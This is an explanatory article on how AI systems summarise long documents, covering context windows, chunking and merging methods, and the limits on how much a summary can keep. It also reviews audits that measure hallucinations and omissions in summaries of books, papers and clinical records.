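# Errors in AI summaries of long documents and their effects on question answering

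## How long documents are summarised and how summaries are used to answer questions

Automatic summarisation uses software to shorten a source, which may be a document, a set of documents or a transcript, while keeping its essential content. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many such summaries, and people use them for court files, medical records, books and reports that they have no time to read in full. The summaries sometimes leave out important content, distort a detail or add a statement that the source does not support. A reader can catch such an error by checking a two-page source, but few readers will check one that runs to several hundred pages, so the error can carry over into the answers they take from the summary.

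### Extractive and abstractive summaries

An extractive summariser copies sentences from the source word for word. *Survey on Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nnadi and Bertini, 2024) explains that the software typically scores each sentence on features such as the frequency of its words and its position in the document, then keeps the highest-ranked ones. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences that paraphrase the source. Some hybrid systems first pick out the important content and then reword it.

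Extractive summaries contain only sentences from the source, but they tend to be repetitive and disjointed because those sentences come from different places and the software does nothing to connect them. Abstractive summaries read more smoothly and can combine points that are many pages apart. Because they aren't limited to the source's wording, they can also get facts wrong, a weakness that Nnadi and Bertini list as an open problem. Language models write abstractive summaries unless a user asks for something else.

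### Tokens and context windows

Language models process text as tokens, which can be single characters, whole words or pieces of long words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that 100 tokens equal about 60 to 80 English words. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) calls a source book-length if it exceeds 100,000 tokens, which is about 60,000 to 80,000 words by Google's estimate.

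A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory, separate from the model's training data. The source, the user's instructions, any earlier conversation and the text the model is generating all count towards the limit, so a source that fills the window leaves no room for a summary.

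Windows are limited largely because nearly all of these models use the transformer architecture, whose self-attention step compares every token with every other token. A source of n tokens requires n² comparisons, and Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020) point out in *Longformer* that time and memory grow at the same rate. A source of 1,000 tokens needs a million comparisons, while one of 100,000 tokens needs ten billion. Developers therefore kept early windows small. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, took 512 tokens, and the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI used for its first book summaries took 2,048.

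### Ways of handling a long source

The simplest way to handle a source that is too long is truncation, which keeps the text up to the model's limit and discards the rest. Researchers often use it as a baseline. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tests it on US court documents averaging about 156,000 tokens, using models with a window of 128,000. For a document of average length, the model never received at least the last 25,000 tokens. If the court's decision was in that part, the model could not have summarised it.

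Sparse attention enlarges the model's window by skipping most comparisons between tokens. In the design by Beltagy and colleagues, the model compares each token only with those in a sliding window of w tokens around it, so the number of comparisons falls from n² to n × w. With w at 512, a source of 100,000 tokens needs about 51 million comparisons instead of ten billion. Distant parts of the text can still influence each other indirectly, because each layer of the transformer passes information one window further, reaching about ℓ × w tokens after ℓ layers. A few chosen tokens also get global attention, which compares them with the whole text. For question answering, these are the tokens of the question. Summarisers of this generation could take in far more than BERT but much less than a book. *CoPERLex* (2025), a paper on summarising legal cases, gives limits of 16,384 tokens for LED (the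 summarising version of Longformer) and LongT5, and 4,096 for PRIMERA.

Some recent models still work from a compressed record of earlier text. The 2026 models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), do this with two kinds of attention. Some layers compress the record moderately and then select the entries most relevant to the current token. Other layers compress it much more and use all of it. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller model of the series, 21 layers select at most 512 entries at a time and 20 layers use a record compressed 128 to 1, which has about 7,800 entries for a source of a million tokens. The model processes the whole source, but at any moment it works from a selection or a condensed version of most of it.

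Another approach is to select passages first and have the model summarise only those. Ou and Lapata try several selection methods. An extractive summariser can pick key sentences, a search engine can retrieve the passages of about 100 words that best match a query, or the model can cite passages as it writes, after which the software keeps the ones cited most often. When the query expresses what a reader wants to know, the result is a question-focused summary, whereas a generic summary is written without knowing what the reader will ask. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) produces question-focused summaries by searching a story for one aspect at a time and asking the model to summarise that aspect. The selection stage is the weak point of any such two-stage system, because the model has no access to a passage that the selection misses. Nnadi and Bertini call this problem cascading errors.

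Hierarchical merging uses the entire source by working through it in pieces. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI developed it for novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their software cut a book into chunks, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The software then joined several neighbouring summaries, the model summarised the joined text, and the process repeated until one summary remained. They trained the model on human-written summaries and on people's choices between pairs of machine summaries. A chunk from the middle of a novel may make little sense alone, so they also gave the model as many of the preceding summaries as would fit. The method also lets a person trace a statement in the final summary back through the intermediate summaries to the page it came from.

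Chang and colleagues describe a simpler version that uses written instructions to an ordinary model and needs no special training. They use one instruction to summarise a chunk, another to merge several summaries, and a third to merge summaries while taking earlier merged summaries into account. The chunks do not overlap, and each ends at the end of a sentence. A source of L tokens cut into chunks of C tokens gives L/C chunks, rounded up. The books in their collection average 190,000 tokens, so a book of average length gives about 47 chunks of 4,096 tokens. If ten summaries fit into one request, the model merges the 47 chunk summaries into five, then merges those five into one. Only the first of the three rounds, in which the model summarises the chunks, uses the text of the book. Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, and they propose using passages from the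 source in the later rounds, either alongside the intermediate summaries or in place of them.

In incremental updating, the model summarises the first chunk, then revises that summary as it reads each later chunk in order. Whenever the summary exceeds a set length (1,200 tokens in the main experiments by Chang and colleagues), the model compresses it before continuing. Chang and colleagues tried this method because the model processes each chunk alongside a summary of what came before, which should help with stories that jump between times or characters. The drawbacks are more complicated instructions and repeated revision of the same text, 46 times for the 47-chunk book. LangChain, a popular programming library, includes both methods under the names "map-reduce" (hierarchical merging) and "refine" (incremental updating).

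Once context windows passed 100,000 tokens, books could also be summarised in one go, a third method that *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models* (2024) lists beside the other two. The user gives a long-context model the full source and asks for a summary. No chunk boundary separates an event from its cause, and there are no intermediate summaries. Coverage or faithfulness may still vary with where content appears in the source or where a statement appears in the summary. Such variation is a position effect. Anthropic also tells developers that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens in the window grows.

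### What current models can take in

The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens, which Google's *Long context* equates with eight English novels of average length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input can take up to 922,000. Gemini 4 has 1,048,576 tokens, which Google divides between the input, the model's reasoning and its output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million for the model, which was released in September 2026. Among models whose weights anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also have windows of a million tokens. xAI's flagship has a smaller window, which *grok-4.6* lists as 500,000 tokens.

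Users of a chat product may get less than these figures. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Fable 5 takes a million tokens when developers connect to it through their own software, but 500,000 in the paid chat service. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so the chat version can still take about 1,250 pages.

A single book, contract or hospital record will therefore usually fit into one request. The older procedures are still useful for larger collections, for smaller models and for reducing costs, since OpenAI doubles its input price for requests above 272,000 tokens. With Claude, at least, a developer whose source is too long must deliberately choose one of these procedures, because Anthropic's interface returns an error instead of silently cutting the input.

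### Faithfulness, coverage, omission and hallucination

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the statements in the summary. Coverage is the share of the source's important content that the summary contains. An omission is important source content that is missing from the summary, and a hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source contradicts or does not support. An invented notice from a town council can illustrate all four:

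> In March the council closed the Mill Lane footbridge after an engineer found rust in two of its eight supports. Repairs will cost £40,000 and should finish in June. Until the bridge reopens, pupils must cross at the main road, where a crossing guard will be on duty in the mornings only.

A flawed summary of it might run:

> The council closed the Mill Lane footbridge after an engineer found rust in all eight supports. Repairs will cost £40,000, which the council will take from its emergency fund. Pupils must cross at the main road until the bridge reopens.

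A checker can assess faithfulness by splitting the summary into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. One reasonable split gives six: the council closed the bridge; it did so after an engineer found rust in the supports; the rust affected all eight supports; repairs will cost £40,000; the money will come from the emergency fund; and pupils must cross at the main road for now. The source supports four of these. The claim about all eight supports contradicts the source, and the claim about the emergency fund adds to it, because the notice contains nothing about where the money will come from.

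Both errors are hallucinations, but they require different checks. A checker can refute a contradiction with a single line of the source. To show that a claim is an addition, the checker has to confirm that no line supports it, which is quick for a three-sentence notice and slow for a 500-page report. An addition may also be true. The council may really use its emergency fund, for example, but the summary is still unfaithful on that point because faithfulness depends only on what the source says. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in the source is therefore faithful.

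To measure coverage, someone must first decide which facts are important. Suppose a parent at the school picks six facts from the notice: the closure, the rust in two of the eight supports, the cost, the June date, the detour and the guard's hours. The summary conveys the closure, the cost and the detour, so its coverage is three out of six. It omits the June date and the guard's hours, and it misstates the extent of the rust, which lowers both faithfulness and coverage. An engineer might choose different facts and get a different figure.

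A summary that said only "The council closed the Mill Lane footbridge" would be perfectly faithful but would cover one fact in six. Some automatic scoring methods therefore check facts in both directions. In one that Ou and Lapata use, fact precision is the share of the machine summary's facts that a human-written reference summary supports, and fact recall is the share of the reference summary's facts that the machine summary supports. Precision resembles faithfulness and recall resembles coverage. They don't match exactly because both scores compare the machine summary with another summary, so a true statement lowers precision if the human writer left it out.

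### Three uses of a summary in question answering

In the first use, a machine answers questions from the summary without consulting the source. Wu and colleagues gave their book summaries to a question-answering model and tested it on NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts. Current products do something similar when a long conversation approaches the limit of the window. A function that Anthropic calls compaction summarises the earlier part so that the conversation can continue. If the flawed summary replaced the council's notice in this way, a later question about how many supports had rusted would get the answer "eight".

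People also answer from summaries, for an examination, a medical decision or a briefing, because it saves time. Nnadi and Bertini report that more than 100,000 scientific articles on the coronavirus were published in 2020 alone, and suggest that summaries covering many documents at once could let readers skip the originals unless they need more detail. A person has background knowledge, and may doubt a claim that looks odd or check it against the source. A parent who wants to know whether a guard will be on duty at the end of the school day will find nothing about guards in the flawed summary, and can then look up the notice, guess, or conclude that there is no guard.

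In the third use, a person reads the summary and then decides what to ask. Chang and colleagues used this process to judge summaries. Their readers went through a summary without seeing the book, marked the passages that confused them and wrote questions about those passages. One summary mentioned "a mysterious man", and the reader asked who he was. Outside a study, the reader might put such questions to a colleague, to the author or to a chatbot that has the full source. Errors in the summary can then affect the question itself. Someone who has read that all eight supports rusted may ask why they all failed at once. This is a false-premise question, meaning that it assumes something untrue of the source. A parent who has read nothing about a crossing guard has no particular reason to ask what happens in the afternoons.

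## What can be worked out before any experiment

A summary is shorter than its source, so it must leave out some facts, and each rewriting is another chance to get a remaining fact wrong. How much these omissions and errors lower a test score depends on whether the question writer worked from the source or the summary.

### A source with 200 facts

In a hypothetical example, a model uses hierarchical merging to summarise a source containing 200 separate facts. The summaries of the pieces keep 100 of the facts, and the merged summary keeps 20 of those. At each step, the model also corrupts 5% of the facts it keeps, for example by changing a number or naming the wrong person. The chance that a fact in the final summary is still right is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so about 18 of the 20 are right.

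Suppose two examiners test someone who has read only the final summary. The first draws questions evenly from the source, and the reader can answer about 18 out of 200, or 9%. The second draws questions from the summary and checks the answers against the source, and the reader gets about 18 out of 20, or 90%. If the second examiner checked the answers against the summary instead, the reader would score 100% and the test would miss the summary's errors.

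In general, suppose the text goes through k rewritings. In the first, the model keeps a share r₁ of the facts and corrupts a share e₁ of those it keeps, and so on up to rₖ and eₖ. The share of facts that reach the summary is R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ, and the share of those that are right is C = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₖ). Then:

- accuracy on questions drawn evenly from the source = R × C
- accuracy on questions drawn evenly from the summary = C

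C measures faithfulness, and R × C measures coverage if every fact counts as important. If the examiner takes half the questions from each text, the expected score in the example is about 50%.

The choice of questions also affects which problem seems worth fixing in the same summary, since source questions draw attention to omissions and summary questions to hallucinations. If the model never corrupted a fact, the score on source questions would rise only from 9% to 10%, but the score on summary questions would rise from 90% to 100%. A summary twice as long, with the same error rates, would double the score on source questions to 18% and leave the score on summary questions at 90%.

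Guessing can hide part of the loss. If the source questions had four answer choices each, a reader who guessed at the 180 missing facts would get about 45 right and score 32% instead of 9%.

### Whether a better summariser could avoid the loss

A better summariser might fit more facts into the same space, but only up to a limit. Computer scientists study this limit through a problem called INDEX, described in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015). Alice has a list of n yes-or-no facts. Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice must send her message before she learns which one. For Bob to answer reliably, the length of the message must grow in proportion to n.

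*Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) includes a short proof for an error rate of one third, and the same steps work for any error rate e below one half. A message of ℓ bits can carry at most ℓ bits of information about the list. If Bob's error rate is e, at most H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits of uncertainty can remain about each fact on average. The message therefore needs at least n × (1 − H(e)) bits. For 200 independent facts, each as likely to be true as false, an error rate of 5% requires at least 143 bits. With 20 bits, Bob must be wrong at least 32% of the time on average, compared with 50% with no message.

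Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, prove that this kind of limit applies to AI summaries that have to answer later questions. At a given error rate, the shortest summary that works is exactly as long as the shortest message in the matching Alice-and-Bob problem. In one example, an AI system has recorded which software packages a project uses, and the user later asks whether any of them are on a list of packages with known security flaws. Because that list could name any package, the summary has to identify every package the project uses, which makes it about as long as the original record.

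Ordinary prose is easier to compress, because much of it is repetitive or easy to guess. Real summarisers can also do much worse than the theoretical limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction function 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether particular items were among them. Its answers were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording which items belong to a set, made far fewer errors in the same space.

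The limit largely disappears if the summariser knows the question, because Alice then needs to send only one bit. This is the reasoning behind question-focused summaries. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) estimate in *What to Keep, What to Forget* that a summariser that doesn't know the question needs as many extra bits as it takes to specify the question, which is about 7.6 for one question out of 200. This estimate is far too low for independent facts, since INDEX without errors takes 200 bits when Alice doesn't know the question.

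### Unequal importance

The example treats all 200 facts as equally important, which no sensible summariser does. *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (2019) names importance as one of two differences between summarising and ordinary data compression, which considers only how likely each piece of information is. (The other is that people read a summary as it stands, whereas software has to decode a compressed file.)

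A calculation that allows for importance uses three numbers for each fact: the chance q that a question is about it, the chance s that the summary includes it, and the chance c that it is correct if included. Expected accuracy is the sum of q × s × c over all facts. In an example with the same error rates as before, 20 of the 200 facts are central, and the 20-fact summary contains 12 of these and eight minor ones.

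| Questions drawn evenly from | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| all 200 facts in the source | 9% |
| the 20 facts in the summary | 90% |
| the 20 central facts | 54% |
| the 180 minor facts | 4% |

A benchmark can fall anywhere in this range. For instance, the questions in NarrativeQA come from Wikipedia summaries of the books and films, which probably favours facts that another summary would also keep. A lawyer looking for one exception in a contract is closer to the last row. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact figures, exceptions and edge cases are lost first when a model condenses a text, because the model keeps the broader pattern.

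One way to account for importance is to sort the questions into levels. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*. They have a model arrange a document's content from main points down to details and write questions for each level. If a level has N questions and k of them can be answered from the summary, the loss for that level is N − k. All questions within a level count equally, but someone still has to decide how much each level matters for the task.

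### Errors that depend on each other

The example also assumes that errors occur independently of one another. This assumption affects how errors are spread across summaries, but not the averages. If it holds, about 13% of the 20-fact summaries would contain no errors. If errors cluster, more summaries will be free of errors and a few will have many. Clustering is likely in practice. People who rated the book summaries of Wu and colleagues reported that the model often confused characters, and one such mix-up can make every later statement about either character wrong.

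The number of rewritings matters more. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) points out that when software merges passages one after another, the early ones may be rewritten at almost every step, while in a tree of merges the number of rewritings grows only with the logarithm of the number of passages. For the 47-chunk book from the previous section, with the illustrative error rate of 5%, 86% of the surviving facts would be right after three rounds of hierarchical merging. With incremental updating, facts from the first chunk could be rewritten 47 times, after which only 9% would be right, and the average over all the chunks would be 37%. The figures for incremental updating are a worst case, because a model that revises a running summary can leave most of its sentences unchanged.

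The formulas allow a different rate for each round, and applying the rate from one round to all of them can be misleading. In a test in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), AI agents, which are programs that use a model to work through long tasks, had to follow three rules that existed only in the conversation. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction. At that rate, only about 2% of the rules would be left after ten compactions (two thirds to the tenth power is 0.02). About one of the three rules actually remained, so the rules that were kept in the first round were much less likely to be lost in later ones.

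Once a summary has replaced the source, further summarising cannot bring back a lost fact. Colaco and Lahjouji had a small model read a document containing 12 facts and repeatedly summarise its notes as it read. At the end it could recall 33% to 56% of the facts, compared with about 95% when it could look up the original passages. A model can sometimes supply a missing fact from background knowledge, but this can also introduce errors. Wu and colleagues' model correctly added that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which the Star Wars passage it was given didn't mention. It also put characters from the original *Hunger Games* trilogy into a summary of the prequel, where they do not appear.

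### What goes wrong when a model reads a book in pieces

Some losses come from how a procedure divides the work. Wu and colleagues described several after building their hierarchical summariser for novels. Their software cut an average book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens and summarised each one. These summaries were usually merged into one in three rounds, so a fact had to survive four rewritings.

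One problem is missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand". Only the rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, and the model summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". Errors like this are worse than the formulas suggest. A marriage proposal matters more to the plot than a dance, so the next merge is more likely to keep the false statement than it would have been to keep the true one.

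A detail may also become important only later, as in a mystery novel where a remark in an early chapter turns out to identify the murderer. The model summarised that chapter without access to later ones, so it had no basis for keeping the remark. Incremental updating has the same weakness, because if the remark has dropped out of the running summary by the last chapter, the model cannot recover it.

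Summaries can lose themes that are spread thinly through a document. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. If a novel contains 40 such hints and each has a 1 in 20 chance of getting into the summary of its passage, an average of two will reach the first merge. The model then has almost no evidence of a theme that a reader of the whole book would notice.

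Finally, errors accumulate from one level to the next. During training, raters compared each merged summary only with the summaries that went into it, not with the book. A merged summary that accurately repeated a false statement could therefore receive the top rating. Wu and colleagues found that whole-book summaries were rated significantly lower than the summaries from any single step, which is consistent with errors accumulating. They thought letting raters consult the original text might have helped, but their models could not process enough of it at once. Ou and Lapata later gave newer models passages from the source during merging, and this consistently worked better than merging summaries alone.

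Reading the whole source in one pass avoids splitting it into pieces, but a long input can confuse the model. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates three sources of loss: connections between pieces, confusion that grows with the length of the input, and flaws in merging the results. Splitting the text can help when confusion grows faster than length and the pieces are largely unrelated. By that reasoning, a collection of separate incident reports is a better candidate for splitting than a novel.

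### People who summarised one another's summaries

*Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) describes an experiment with human writers that can separate the effect of length from that of repeated rewriting. It started with 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. One online worker shortened an abstract to about 1,000 characters, another shortened that summary to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and 64. Each abstract went through eight such chains. For comparison, other workers summarised the original abstract directly at each of the five lengths. The researchers tracked whether each summary captured, omitted or contradicted the main facts.

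The final summary in a chain is the product of five rewritings, and a direct summary of the same length is the product of one. With an error rate of 5% per rewriting, the formula for C gives 77% of the surviving facts correct in the chain's final summary and 95% in the direct summary. The experiment found a difference in the same direction. The chains captured fewer facts in full than the direct summaries did. They also contradicted the source more often, by a margin that grew as the chains went on.

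The damage was uneven, however, and was greatest for conclusions, which the chains represented correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. At 64 characters, conclusions made up 4% of the fully captured facts in the chains and 13% in the direct summaries. Details about the participants made up 29% in the chains and 14% in the direct summaries. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but that the pattern reversed after the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. The final summary in one chain contradicted that conclusion.

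The results also suggest that the rate of loss is not constant. Facts became less likely to survive each further step, whereas the rules in the compaction test became more likely to. This may be because the human writers had to halve the text every time, while an agent's summaries can stay about the same length. Unlike facts, key words and phrases became more likely to survive as a chain went on, so a summary can keep the vocabulary of its source after it has lost the meaning.

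A good summary could help the next writer. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked separately at summaries written from the best of the eight summaries at the previous step. These captured most kinds of facts at least as well as direct summaries did, except for the conclusion and the main description of the treatment. They probably did so well because a clear text of 500 characters is easier to summarise than 2,000 characters of medical jargon. The comparison somewhat favours the chains, because it includes only summaries based on the best previous ones but direct summaries of all qualities. Writers who worked from the worst summary passed on its errors, so the error rate at one step depends partly on the quality of the step before.

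The writers were lay people working on short medical texts, and language models may not make the same mistakes. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports a similar test in which models mainly translated a text back and forth between languages. Longer chains again distorted the content more, even though the models were not asked to shorten it.

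## What human checkers find in summaries of long documents

Real error rates, unlike the invented ones in the worked examples, come from audits, in which people compare summaries with their sources. Auditing summaries of long documents takes so much reading that most teams check a few hundred summaries at most. Teams also count errors in different units, such as sentences, claims, clinical details or whole summaries, so the same frequency of errors can appear as a low percentage in one audit and a high percentage in another.

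### Summarisers with short input limits

*How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) audited BART and PEGASUS, two summarisers from before the chatbot era that could take in only 1,024 tokens. To measure how much such a limit leaves out, annotators first traced every sentence in the human-written summaries of 700 scientific papers and 100 US government reports to the place in the document where the idea appears. A model limited to the first 1,000 tokens would miss about 80% of this key content, compared with about 40% at 4,000 tokens and 20% at 8,000. The second thousand tokens held more of the key content than the first, so the standard cut-off fell just before a richer part of the text.

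The team then built versions of both models with input limits of 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Some versions read from the start of the document, using sparse attention for the higher limits. For the others, software picked the sentences that shared the most wording with the human summary. A real system has no human summary to compare against, so these versions show roughly what near-perfect sentence selection could achieve.

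Three annotators checked the 4,190 sentences in 408 machine summaries, half of papers and half of reports. They looked for seven types of error: the wrong action or relation, the wrong person or thing, the wrong circumstances (such as time or place), a pronoun or other reference to the wrong thing, a false link between sentences, content from outside the document, and grammar too broken to understand. On average, 84% of the annotators agreed with the majority verdict on a sentence. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

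About 35% of the summaries of papers and 81% of the summaries of reports contained a factual error. Even the best versions made errors in 21% of their summaries of papers and 60% of their summaries of reports. Part of the gap between papers and reports probably exists because the creators of the collection of papers had already cleaned up the text.

Coverage improved more readily than accuracy. With each extra 1,000 tokens of input, BART conveyed about three percentage points more of the human summary's main ideas, but the gain in factual accuracy was statistically significant only for BART on scientific papers. The versions that worked from selected sentences generally conveyed more of the main ideas than those that read continuous text, but often made more factual errors. Koh and colleagues suggest that the models had more trouble working out how sentences were connected when they came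 from different places. ROUGE, the usual automatic score at the time, counts the words and phrases that a machine summary shares with a human one. In this audit, it tracked coverage but not accuracy.

### Books checked by people who had already read them

Few people will read a whole novel just to check a summary, so for *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. Together they covered 26 books averaging about 121,000 tokens. All but one were fiction, and nearly all came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have learned the plots during training.

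Five models each summarised every book in about 600 tokens, using hierarchical merging. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 atomic claims. For each claim, the reader chose one of four labels (faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify), explained the choice and quoted evidence from the book where possible. The reader also commented on each summary as a whole. Checking the summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200.

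| Model | Largest chunk (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Could not verify | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 7% | 2% | under 1% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 12% | 8% | 3% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 13% | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 17% | 11% | 3% | 65% |

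Claude 3 Opus could process most of the books in one piece, which may have made its summaries more faithful. But large chunks can't be the only reason, because GPT-4 Turbo also processed large chunks, and its summaries were no more faithful than those of GPT-4, which processed 2,048 tokens at a time.

To test the readers' reliability, Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims, with a kappa of 0.62. Kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here c is about 0.77, because most claims are faithful and two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would often agree. In all 46 cases the team examined, readers also gave the same label to a claim that appeared in both the first and last summaries they checked.

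Only four summaries were entirely faithful, and two came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the least faithful models. With 23 claims per summary and 72% of them faithful, it would produce an entirely faithful summary less than once in 2,000 attempts if errors were independent. It produced two in 26, which suggests that errors cluster, so that a model handles some books well and gets others badly wrong.

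The team studied 205 of the unfaithful claims in detail. About 39% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 32% misdescribed an event. Refuting half of the claims required indirect reasoning. One summary of the fantasy romance *Divine Rivals* described a character as under pressure from his father to join the family business. The reader objected that the father bribes people to get his son his dream job. A checker who searched the book for a sentence denying the pressure might not find one.

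In their comments on whole summaries, readers complained about missing content roughly as often as about factual errors. Kim and colleagues sorted the omissions into events, details, characters, relationships and themes. Depending on the model, 33% to 65% of summaries lacked key events, and 17% to 38% lacked significant details about characters, events or objects. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out an important character in 23% of their summaries. These figures count the summaries in which a reader noticed a gap, and don't measure how much of the book was missing. Still, a faithful summary can leave out important parts of the book. Readers complained of omissions in half of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4 Turbo drew more such complaints than GPT-4 although the two were equally faithful.

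Readers also found that some summaries gave too much space to the ending at the expense of the beginning. This happened in at least 20% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 8% of those by GPT-4 Turbo, the two models that received the text in the largest chunks. The models may favor the ending because of its position in the text, or because plots are resolved there. Only an experiment that moves content around can separate the two explanations.

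Acknowledgements and author biographies printed after the story also affected 19% to 35% of the summaries by the four models other than Claude 3 Opus. One summary attributed themes of the digital age to a story that isn't set in the modern world, apparently because the book ended with the author's social media accounts. Claude 3 Opus avoided such mistakes, but for two books it declined to merge its partial summaries because their contents did not fit together.

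### Automatic checks of the same claims

Human checking cost $40 per summary, so Kim and colleagues tested whether a model could do it instead. They used 723 claims about seven books. Readers had marked 69 of the claims unfaithful and the rest faithful. The model judged one claim at a time, with no evidence, the passages the reader had quoted, five short passages found by a search engine, or the whole book.

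A checker that called every claim faithful would be right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. The team instead calculated a separate F1 score for each label. For unfaithful claims, F1 combines precision (the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful claims that are flagged). The best checker, Claude 3 Opus given the whole book, scored 0.96 on faithful claims but only 0.58 on unfaithful ones. If its precision and recall were equal, it would flag about 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flag about 29 faithful ones.

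GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 on unfaithful claims when given the whole book, 0.25 when given the search results and 0.26 when given the readers' own quotations. The last score is the most surprising because those quotations had satisfied a human reader, but that reader already knew the rest of the story. A quotation often contained only "he" or "she" where the claim had a name, and no short passage can establish who the protagonist is or whether a theme runs through the book.

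*LongNovel* (2026) tests how well current models, including GPT-5.2 and a version of DeepSeek-V4, detect hallucinations in 600 summaries of sources between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long, and describes the test as challenging for them. Half of the summaries contain hallucinations by design, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often summarisers produce them. Models produced some of these hallucinations naturally, and the researchers inserted the others. Two people who reviewed some of the summaries reached an agreement of 0.90, but they saw each flawed summary next to a sound one of the same text, which a reader wouldn't normally have.

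### Clinical records

In medicine, checkers can also judge how much harm an error might do. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) examines the paragraph in a discharge summary that recounts a patient's hospital stay. The researchers trained LED, the summarising version of Longformer, on about 82,000 admissions to a New York hospital. Six clinicians then checked 29 of its summaries against 703 clinical notes. The patients all had HIV, chosen because such patients often have several illnesses and complicated stays.

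The clinicians judged individual elements of each summary, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a follow-up plan. An average summary had 27 elements, and 18% of them were wrong in some way. About 11% had incorrect details, 4% did not appear in the notes at all, and 3% were misleading because they lacked a detail. This last category covers only elements that the summary mentions, so the clinicians did not count a diagnosis that was left out completely.

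The checkers rated 57% of the incorrect details and 37% of the missing ones as critical, meaning that the error could harm the patient's present or future treatment. This comes to about two critical errors per summary. The error rate also rose from the beginning of a summary to the end. Adams and colleagues suggest that the model may lose accuracy as it writes more, or that the later sentences may deal with harder topics than the lists of diagnoses near the start.

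Some errors came from copying the source word for word. One summary repeated a reassuring phrase from an earlier note, although the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge. Extractive summaries can fail in the same way, because a sentence that was true when it was written may be false by the time of the summary.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The doctors' notes were only about 800 words long, so this audit shows what can go wrong even with a short source. The researchers instructed the models to add nothing that was not in the note. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary independently and initially agreed on 92% to 96% of their judgements, depending on the type of error. These percentages are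 not adjusted for chance agreement, and they were probably high partly because most sections of a summary contained no errors.

GPT-4 omitted relevant information in 47% of its summaries and hallucinated in 42%. In 10%, it made statements that the note contradicted, which were classed separately as inaccuracies. If these also count as hallucinations, between 42% and 52% of the summaries contained a hallucination. One third of the summaries had no errors, compared with one tenth for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 most often left out findings from the physical examination. Its hallucinations were mostly in the plan for the patient, where it added details such as specialist appointments that nobody had arranged.

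The study's design somewhat inflated the hallucination rate. Privacy rules had required the hospital to remove identifying details from the notes, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations filled in the resulting gaps, which complete records would not have. The most dangerous error was one of these. GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine, and a senior doctor rated the error's potential harm 6 on a scale from 0 to 7. The average over all errors was only 0.57, and the other two errors rated 4 or more were both omissions.

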